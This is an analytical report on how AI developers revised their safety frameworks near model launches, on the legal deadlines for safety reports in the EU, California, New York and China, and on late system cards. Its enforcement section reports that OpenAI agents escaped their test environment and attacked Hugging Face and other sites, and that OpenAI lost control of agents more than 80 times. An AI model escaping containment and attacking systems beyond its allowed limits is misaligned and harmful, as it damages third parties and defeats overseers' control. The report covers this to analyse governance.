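On 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level first. It said that capability thresholds do not naturally come in levels, so reviewing the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards would be more practical. The same version of its policy added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes and split the threshold for automated AI research in two.

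On 14 May, Anthropic changed the security requirements for ASL-3. The old text required the company to defend against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded any insider who was sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic reasoned that a weapons disaster would probably involve many people getting past a model's filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk.

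Claude Opus 4 came out on 22 May, 52 days after the first of these changes and eight days after the second. It was the first model for which Anthropic activated ASL-3. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that in internal tests the model had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on how to make biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a "precautionary and provisional" measure. It said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4.

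The same day, the online publication Obsolete objected that Anthropic had released an ASL-3 model without keeping its promise about ASL-4. A company spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose changes and the board must approve them after consulting the trust. After the article was published, Anthropic added that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the warning-sign evaluations were still missing.

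Anthropic's records support part of the complaint. The changelog gives March 2025, not October 2024, as the date of the decision to drop the promise. The March entry on the updates page describes the changes as "minor updates" and mentions the new commitment to review the thresholds, but not the promise it replaced. Anthropic did not hide the change, which was visible in a marked-up copy linked from the same page, but it did not draw attention to it either.

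Anthropic kept the promise that affected the public most directly, which was to have the stronger safeguards running when customers got access. The company later said that the policy had pushed it to build them, and its plans from October 2024 fit that account. But the change removed a check on Anthropic's own judgement about ASL-4, because the company could compare Opus 4 only with a general description of the next level, not with tests it had picked before it had the model. Nothing public suggests that such tests would have led to a different conclusion.

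The edit about insiders is harder to defend. It relaxed a standard that Anthropic was about to apply for the first time, and the reasons for it would have been just as good in October 2024. An innocent explanation is that people notice the parts of a rule that make no sense when they are about to certify that they comply with it, because that is when they read it most carefully. Anthropic may also have failed to meet the old requirement, in which case it would have had to delay the launch or break its own policy. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

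### The pledge to pause

Nine months later, Anthropic dropped the central promise of its policy in version 3.0, which no longer commits the company to pause training or hold back a model whenever its safeguards fall short. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The announcement, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), gives a fuller explanation. When Anthropic wrote the original policy, it expected that a model reaching a threshold would alarm governments and other companies into acting together. But its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. By the time longer studies produced results, stronger models were available.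 Governments did little, and some of the safeguards envisaged for the higher levels looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which says that security good enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argues in the new policy that if one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. It therefore promises to delay development and release in only two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer believes it is well ahead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety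 argument, Anthropic will wait until it can match them.

That leaves out the situation Anthropic says it is worried about, when a rival with weak safeguards is close behind. The company could still pause then, and says it would strongly consider it, but it has not promised to. This is a large loss, because a developer with no close rivals gives up little by waiting and hardly needs a promise to do it.

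Anthropic says that it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, and it had not declared any model to be above them. But on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new version took effect, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". So its models were already approaching one of the old thresholds when it changed the rule.

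The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. Anthropic argues that a promise it could not keep alone would have been worse. It says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have kept the form of the old policy while defeating its purpose.

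Anthropic also took on new duties to explain publicly why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and to share its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees. It publishes goals with target dates but says they are not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of old goals so readers can check them. In February 2026, Anthropic aimed to build an internal system by 1 January 2027 that could find weaknesses in its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It says it reached the goal on 6 October, by its own assessment.

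The threshold for automated AI research now matters more because it determines when the remaining promises to delay apply. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold for acceleration would not count as crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors kept the overall pace of progress constant. It argued that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway improvement, and that steady progress is no sign of this. The argument is coherent, but the promises may apply later than they would if the speedup from AI tools were enough to cross the threshold. At least part of the policy still has some effect. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report, relays that Anthropic activated part of it in November, shortly before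 its planned stock-market listing.

### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and described it as "a living document" (OpenAI, 2023). The April 2025 revision simplified the capability levels and moved the risk of mass persuasion from the framework to other company policies. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

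That changed within three months. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack capabilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it said it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's explanation that most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI told reporters that the break-in at Hugging Face was not the only reason, according to the Free Press Journal.

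OpenAI announced new rules eleven days after a model may have reached the top level of the old ones, which invites suspicion. But it kept the old rules in force in the meantime, and kept many Astra-related projects on hold until they could meet a stricter security standard. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached Critical under the existing framework. If it had wanted to avoid the Critical label, it could have finished rewriting the rules first.

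The practical changes that OpenAI announced in August also made its work more expensive. It began monitoring all reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that staff must stop the process if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Constantin reports that OpenAI had underestimated the capabilities of the model that broke into Hugging Face and so had not been monitoring it. The old rules allowed that gap, which is a good reason to change them.

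OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement by mid-November 2026, when it described the safety reviews it now requires between stages of development. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the new thresholds will be stricter. It is also uncertain who will apply them. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

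### Improved rules and weakened ones

The case for letting developers revise their rules is strong. In 2023 people used AI models mainly as chat programs, and nobody could have written good rules for models that break into computers on their own. Some early rules were also mistaken. Anthropic found that its rule of assessing models every three months made teams rush their tests and left them no time to improve their methods. A developer that kept such a rule to look consistent would make its models less safe.

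The case against relying on these promises is that developers tend to change a rule when following it would be expensive. Suppose that delaying a launch to obey a safety rule would cost a developer $200 million, and that openly breaking the rule would cost $300 million in lost customers and departing staff. The developer would obey. But if it could rewrite the rule beforehand and lose only $50 million from the resulting criticism, it would do that and launch on time. The rule would then restrain the developer no more than a $50 million fine, however strict its wording. It would still prevent a launch that was worth only $30 million more than waiting.

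A change shortly before a launch is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because developers launch models so often. If a company releases a major model every 90 days, a change made on a random day has a 58% chance of falling within 52 days before a launch. So the 52 days between Anthropic's March 2025 edit and the launch of Opus 4 are almost no evidence. The May edit came eight days before the launch, and a random change has only a 9% chance of falling that close. It also concerned the standard that Opus 4 was the first model to need. Coincidence is therefore unlikely, but the explanation could still be innocent, since someone preparing to meet the standard would also have been reading it that week.

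Published reasons help if they are dated and readers can compare them with what the company knew at the time. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and in the same update it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The admission makes its explanation for the change more believable, because a company trying to hide a breach would not have mentioned it. But reasons are easy to write, and Anthropic gave some for every change to its policy. A reason is more convincing if it refers to something the company has recently learned, as the explanation for the longer interval did and the one for the insider edit did not.

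Advance notice of changes would be better evidence. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it can relax a requirement and rely on the change the same day. If it had to wait 60 days, neither of the two edits in spring 2025 would have applied to Opus 4, and the company would have had to meet the old terms, delay the launch or admit to an exception. The waiting period should cover only changes that relax a rule, so that a developer that discovers a new danger can tighten its rules at once. It should also start before the developer has test results for the model concerned, because a company that saw a bad result early could otherwise give notice and wait out the period.

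The direction of the changes also matters. If developers revise their rules because they have learned more, some changes should make the rules stricter, since people err by making rules too loose as well as too strict. Counting stricter and looser changes would be misleading, though, because a developer can add ten reporting duties and drop the one rule that could stop a launch. Version 3.0, for example, requires Anthropic to tell the public and its own staff more but rarely requires the company to wait. OpenAI's changes in August 2026 look better on this measure, because the company immediately gave up computing power and delayed work to make them.

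Judging developers by how often they rewrite their rules favours vague rules. Anthropic's promise about ASL-4 was specific enough that a journalist noticed its removal. The current policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety, and Anthropic explains that lists of required controls proved too rigid. Its executives could accept a weaker argument than they would have accepted a year earlier without changing the policy.

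## What does the law require, and by when?

Developers can't change a statute the week before a launch, as they can their own safety frameworks. The European Union's rules for the most capable general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California's SB 53 followed in January 2026. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, calls SB 53 the first American law to regulate frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

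Most deadlines in these laws run from a model's release, and very few from the start of training. The table lists the main duties, with "Code" meaning the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies sign it voluntarily and can then use it to show they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories send their reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

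| Law | Document | What triggers it | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Notice of a model with systemic risk | The model reaches a computing threshold, or the developer learns that it will | 2 weeks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| EU Code | Safety framework | The notice above | 4 weeks after the notice, and at least 2 weeks before release | AI Office | As above, if the lapse also breaches the Act |
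| EU Code | Model report | Release in the EU | Day of release, or up to 15 working days later with an interim report | AI Office | As above |
| EU Code | Updated model report | The case for accepting the risk weakens, or six months pass for a top model | A reasonable time, but before release if the developer changed the model on purpose | AI Office | As above |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code | Report of a serious incident | The developer learns that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office | As above |
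| California SB 53 | Safety framework | The company counts as a large frontier developer | Review every year; publish changes within 30 days | The public | $1m per violation |
| California SB 53 | Transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Before or at release | The public | $1m per violation |
| California SB 53 | Summary of risk assessments on internal use | None; it recurs | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services | $1m per violation |
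| California SB 53 | Report of a critical safety incident | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Framework and report on each new model | As in California | As in California | The public | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
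| New York RAISE Act | Report of a safety incident | The developer determines that one has happened | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | As above |
| China's 2023 generative AI measures | Security assessment and filing | A company offers the public a service that could influence opinion | In practice, before launch | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of the service |

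### The European Union

The AI Act applies its strictest rules to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if training it takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetical steps. Developers budget their computing in advance, so they usually know before a run starts whether it will pass this threshold. The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can therefore fall before training ends, and occasionally before it begins. But the developer only has to show in the notice that the model meets the threshold, and doesn't have to assess the dangers of the run first or wait for a reply.

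Article 55 requires the developer to test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. These include risks from developing the model as well as from releasing and using it. The article sets no deadlines except that incidents must be reported "without undue delay", so the dates come from the Code.

Suppose a company new to the field decides on 1 March to train a model above the threshold. It notifies the Commission on 15 March, so its framework is due on 12 April. If training started on 2 March, the company could train for almost six weeks before it had to have a framework. The deadline hardly matters for an established developer, since it will already have a framework.

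The Code is stricter about releases. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and must give the AI Office their model report by the same day. If the office considers that a company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 working days late, provided that it sends an interim report on time explaining why it decided to go ahead. A company that releases a model on Monday 1 March 2027 could then deliver the full report on 22 March. The company should already have finished the assessment by launch, so the extra time is for writing it up. The interim report records the company's reasons at launch, so officials can check whether they have changed by the time the full report arrives.

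The Code also comes close to requiring signatories to act on the results. They may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. This requires much more than publishing a report. But each company writes and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the AI Office does not approve the result before launch. In the hypothetical launch on 26 March, the executives could comply whether they fixed the date in February or waited for the internal report, because in both cases the company finished the assessment before release.

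During development, signatories must run quicker tests at "trigger points" they choose. The Code suggests defining these by, for example, elapsed time, training compute or stage of development. If a company chooses them well, it could catch a dangerous ability halfway through a run, while stopping would still waste fairly little work. Otherwise, it will learn little before the run ends.

It is unclear whether the Act applies to models used only inside the company that developed them. The Act mostly regulates models that companies put on the market, and its preamble suggests that it may not cover a model used for purely internal processes if those processes aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exempts a model that only its own researchers use.

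The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion, which would make the cost of a two-week delay look small. The Commission can also request documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. Document requests could matter most for establishing whether a plan was written before a decision, because officials could ask for dated drafts and approval records that never appear in a system card. A company that ignores such a request or answers it misleadingly faces fines up to the same limit.

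### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 puts most of its duties on large frontier developers. These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company can therefore have to publish a framework as soon as it starts its first training run of that size, although the law doesn't require an assessment of that run.

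A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so notice can come after the change. If the law had applied in May 2025, Anthropic could have relaxed its rule on insiders on 14 May, released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May and explained the change on 13 June, three weeks after the launch. Anthropic published its change before the launch, which is earlier than California now requires.

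The report on each new model is due "before, or concurrently with" its release, so a developer can finish it on the morning of the launch. A large developer must include a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The report must give the model's release date, but not when testing ended or when executives committed to the launch, so a reader can't use it to work out whether the testing or the commitment came first.

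Readers could learn more from the framework itself, which must describe how the company reviews its assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. If a developer writes that executives will not set a launch date until they have read the final test results, it must follow that rule or risk a penalty. Developers may therefore prefer vaguer wording, such as a promise that executives will "consider relevant evidence", which would be very hard to break.

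Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer may set another reasonable schedule. If staff start using a model the day after a summary is sent, the state may not hear about it for almost three months. The summaries are also exempt from public-records requests, which the challengers in the whaling case used to find some of their evidence.

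The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size. In the earlier example, delaying a launch by two weeks cost $50 million. If one maximum fine were the only consequence, the developer would save $49 million by breaking the rule. Bad publicity, angry staff and trouble with other regulators will probably do more than the fine to make companies comply.

New York's final law closely follows California's but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The bill the legislature originally passed would have banned developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have given the state grounds to challenge a launch even if the developer had published a report on time and followed its own framework. The ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

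Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028. Auditors with access to minutes, e-mails and drafts could compare when a plan was written with when the decision was made, dates that outsiders can't see. The audits will help less if auditors check only that each required document exists, and not when executives committed to a launch. Many decisions will be too late to change by the time auditors review them, but a developer that expects an audit has a reason to write its plan before it decides.

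### China

China comes closest to requiring approval before release, but mainly for a different kind of risk. Under its 2023 measures, companies must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if they offer the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. In practice, they must do this before launch.

Much of the testing concerns the service's answers. A 2024 document from China's cybersecurity standards committee calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, on subjects including political content, discrimination and privacy. Reviewers read the answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 of these questions and must find at least 90% of the answers acceptable.

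China's regulator can keep a service off the market, so its review can change a launch, unlike a report sent to the EU's AI Office on the day of release. But a model could pass the review while being very good at breaking into computers. The measures also exempt research and development that a company hasn't offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover training runs or purely internal use.

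### How OpenAI fits its practice to the rules

OpenAI, for example, uses its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 both as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the European Code. Its model reports also serve as the transparency reports California requires. OpenAI OpCo is responsible for complying in the United States and OpenAI Ireland in the EU.

OpenAI publishes details of its assessments when a model launches, which is the latest California allows. It publishes material changes to its framework within 30 days, which is also California's limit, and reviews the whole framework at least once a year.

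Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests whether the model may have reached a more dangerous tier for cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control. In the middle tier for cyberattacks, for instance, a model can automate attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI will not release the model without further safeguards. OpenAI has written this commitment into its SB 53 framework, so California can enforce it.

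OpenAI's framework has fewer enforceable requirements earlier in a model's development. Assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", and the framework covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. OpenAI gives the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that the risk has changed as two possible triggers for its quicker tests. The list isn't meant to be complete, but neither trigger is a fixed point in training. The framework requires no assessment before a training run.

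Harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, also gets less attention before release. OpenAI considers monitoring after release the better defence for many of these risks, because they depend on how people use the model. That is plausible, but it means some of the evidence will arrive only once the model is in use.

None of this shows that OpenAI is breaking the law, which requires little more at those stages. The safety cases that OpenAI proposed in September for its reinforcement learning runs would go further than any duty in the table.

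OpenAI has two frameworks, and it is unclear whether SB 53 requires it to comply with both. The law requires a company to comply with its legal framework, and OpenAI has given that role to the newer document. OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to severe risks, including where that approach goes beyond the law. If a promise appears only in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could argue that breaking it does not violate SB 53. A prosecutor could answer that OpenAI describes the two documents as jointly setting out its practices, or could sue under another law.

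### Enforcement so far

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI was treating the model as High for cyberattack capability. The group argued that the Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

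The dispute was over what OpenAI's own text meant. California sets no standard for when a model is too dangerous to release, so a critic has to show that the company broke one of its own promises. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by clarifying the sentence before the launch, and SB 53 would have let it publish the clarification up to 30 days after making it.

The largest case uses older laws. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that one claim falls under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a community or a considerable number of people. No court has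 ruled on either claim.

The state's claim about timing concerns testing. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. The office says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped the test environment.

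It matters which of those verbs is right. If managers saw the signs and continued, they had the evidence in time but it didn't influence them. If nobody noticed, the evidence never reached the people who could have stopped the tests, and a better report would not have helped without better monitoring. OpenAI says it learned of the problem only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. That supports "missed", but it also supports the state's complaint that OpenAI wasn't watching closely enough.

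California also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report. If the court accepts that this misled the public, consumer law will apply to a promise that OpenAI might say SB 53 does not cover.

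California wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI has told Attorney General Bonta that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations and held both named OpenAI entities liable for each, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people who read a misleading statement. The other demands are more serious. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

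*California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies obstructing the investigation and objects that the state has singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. OpenAI says it briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. The state disagrees about the severity and cites a June break-in at an Australian government health statistics portal.

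The evidence from a lawsuit may matter more than the penalties. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over documents, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Lawyers could then see who received a warning and what they did next. A settlement before trial could keep much of this private.

The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an industry-wide investigation, and 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records about Hugging Face. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that a group of states told OpenAI to stop the kind of tests that led to the attack until it could show it could run them in a controlled way. The states were asking for something like a safety case, but they asked in a letter, which OpenAI could decline to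 follow unless a court ordered it to comply.

### A proposal to require assessment before training

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader law based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The first is mandatory risk assessments, which Anthropic has long supported for models that companies sell. Amodei would also require them before training and before internal deployment. The other principles are testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control of the overall pace of development. Anthropic says it has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

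The change in timing would matter because executives would see the evidence before they had paid for the run. But it would not make them act on that evidence. A developer that expected others to bear most of the harm might read the report and start the run anyway.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports but doubts that a law could make the reports hard for a determined company to game. He cites Anthropic, which wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He thinks this shows that the company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real" if it needs to. He has found companies' published reports useful, and sometimes embarrassing for the companies, but thinks they work only when the writers respect the spirit of the exercise.

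A company may reasonably want a legal text that it is sure it can obey and an internal policy that aims higher, so having two documents isn't proof of bad faith. But the legal text will then tend to contain only the promises the company is least worried about breaking.

If Amodei's plan contains an answer, it is to combine the reports with audits and embedded evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's. Evaluators could compare a report with what staff were saying and doing at the time. Mowshowitz accepts that this could help but says the companies have given evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

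A rule about timing is at least harder to game than a rule about quality. An inspector would need expertise, and perhaps evidence of what its writers believed, to prove that a risk report was insincere, but only a reliable timestamp to check that it existed on the day the training run started. Even an evasive report then becomes a fixed prediction that others can compare with what the model does.

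Liability could supply some of the missing pressure to act. Amodei argues that a company that obeys an AI law should still be open to lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care. If a developer trained a model despite a warning in its own assessment, people harmed by the model could show that warning to a court. This gives executives a reason to take a bad report seriously, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to stop anyone from writing one. Campaigners already use developers' warnings in this way. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX cite as evidence Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

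## How often are safety reports published by the day of release?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published system cards on launch day for several of their most important models. But OpenAI, Google and xAI have released other well-known models weeks before publishing a card, or without one. Meta's main safety report of spring 2026 is dated 20 days after the launch.

The table shows the publication lag for some prominent releases. Journalists and bloggers wrote about several of these models because a report was missing, so the table can't be used to estimate the percentage of all releases that had a report by release day.

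| Model | Developer | Released | Safety report | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | OpenAI | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April 2025 | No system card | – |
| o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
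| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | None of its own | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | None of its own | – |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 8 April 2026 | Dated 28 April 2026 | 20 days, going by that date |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 0 |

### The late cards of 2025

OpenAI offered deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes long answers, to customers for more than three weeks before publishing its safety report. A month later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it promoted as its most capable model yet, and published the safety report after a similar delay.

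The Gemini case drew more criticism because Google had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on all major releases more powerful than the current state of the art. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that the new model almost certainly qualified. A Google spokesperson told them on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". Google published the six-page card about two weeks later.

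Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its commitments (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Read literally, that may be right, because the White House pledge, as the two reporters describe it, covers which models need a report and what the report should contain, but not when it is due. Still, a hospital choosing a model in the first week of April would have had no model card to read for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

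Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, noticed that the card left out important results, such as details of attempts to trick the model into giving instructions for biological weapons. He thought this suggested that Google hadn't finished its safety tests before the launch, and perhaps still hadn't. He also offered a more innocent explanation, that Google had finished the tests but now held back the results until a model was available to all its users. Outsiders can't tell from the delay which explanation is right.

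In *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) found no safety report for Grok 4 eight days after its launch, and xAI did not answer questions about whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

Meanwhile, users were discovering the model's problems. It sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions, and xAI changed the model's instructions to stop this. The company published a card in August, after making this change, so readers couldn't assume that the card described what customers had received in July. A developer that publishes late can also decide what to emphasise after learning what the public has noticed.

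### What the dates can show

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April, but the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, 20 days later. On launch day, Meta published *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a post that introduced a new series of "Safety & Preparedness Reports". Meta wrote that it was detailing the first of them that day and that it had tested the model extensively before deployment. Meta's filing on training data, *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), confirms that it put the model on the EU market on 8 April.

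Meta may have published a first version at launch and revised it later, in which case the true lag is zero. Or the post may have announced a document that wasn't ready. The difference matters more in 2026 than in 2025 because California now requires a report by the day of release.

According to the report, Meta concluded that without safeguards the model would probably reach Meta's "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons, so it added protections and tested them before release. Outside testers also found a handful of ways around the model's rules, and Meta fixed most of them before launch. If this account is accurate, at least some of the findings came early enough to be useful, even though the report was published 20 days late.

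A safety report can also be published on the day of release even though executives fixed the date before testing ended, as in the hypothetical launch on 26 March.

Late cards do put users at a disadvantage, which is easier to measure. If a developer releases a major model every 90 days, a 23-day lag covers about a quarter of each model's time as the newest, and a 42-day lag covers almost half. During that time, customers sign contracts and outside researchers decide which models to examine without the developer's own account of the risks.

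Lags are also a poor measure of how good the tests were. Meta's card for Llama 4 in April 2025 was about as short as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro and drew similar complaints. The shared card for o3 and o4-mini, published the same month, was much longer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, counted 31.5 pages in it, about half on severe risks (*Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2025).

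The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades the substance of nine companies' risk assessments, including their dangerous-capability tests and use of outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Mistral, the leading European developer, received an F, as did DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. The institute complained that xAI had no data on its models' ability to do AI research and no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision, problems that publishing its cards sooner would not fix.

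If critics judge developers only by how long after a release they publish its safety report, the easiest response is to publish a short card on launch day. Developers might then never publish some of the missing detail, because they would already have met the standard.

### "Preview", "not a frontier model" and "Pro"

A developer can also avoid a lag by saying that no report is due yet. Google first offered Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental", then called it a "preview", and said that a detailed technical report would follow when it made the final version fully available. The final version became fully available in June, so under Google's rule the public could use the model for almost three months before the detailed report was due.

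The risk to the public depends on who can use a model and what it can do, not on whether it is called a preview, and Google was offering this preview widely to American college students. There is still a reasonable case for waiting to publish a long report, because developers use previews partly to collect feedback, and some of the report will be out of date if they change the model before the final release. A short report at the start, followed by a fuller one, would have met both concerns. Google could have published the six pages in March if its tests were complete.

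The public may get little safety information before a report is published. For example, Google's December 2024 launch post for Gemini 2.0 Flash said that the company's Responsibility and Safety Committee had reviewed the model's risks. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a standard format for reporting tests, points out that the post gave no concrete safety findings and did not name the benchmarks used in the review.

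OpenAI used a different exemption for GPT-4.1. It said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model", since o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. The exemption fits the wording of the 2023 White House pledge, which covers only models more powerful than the state of the art. Writing a long report on every small or outdated model would also be wasteful.

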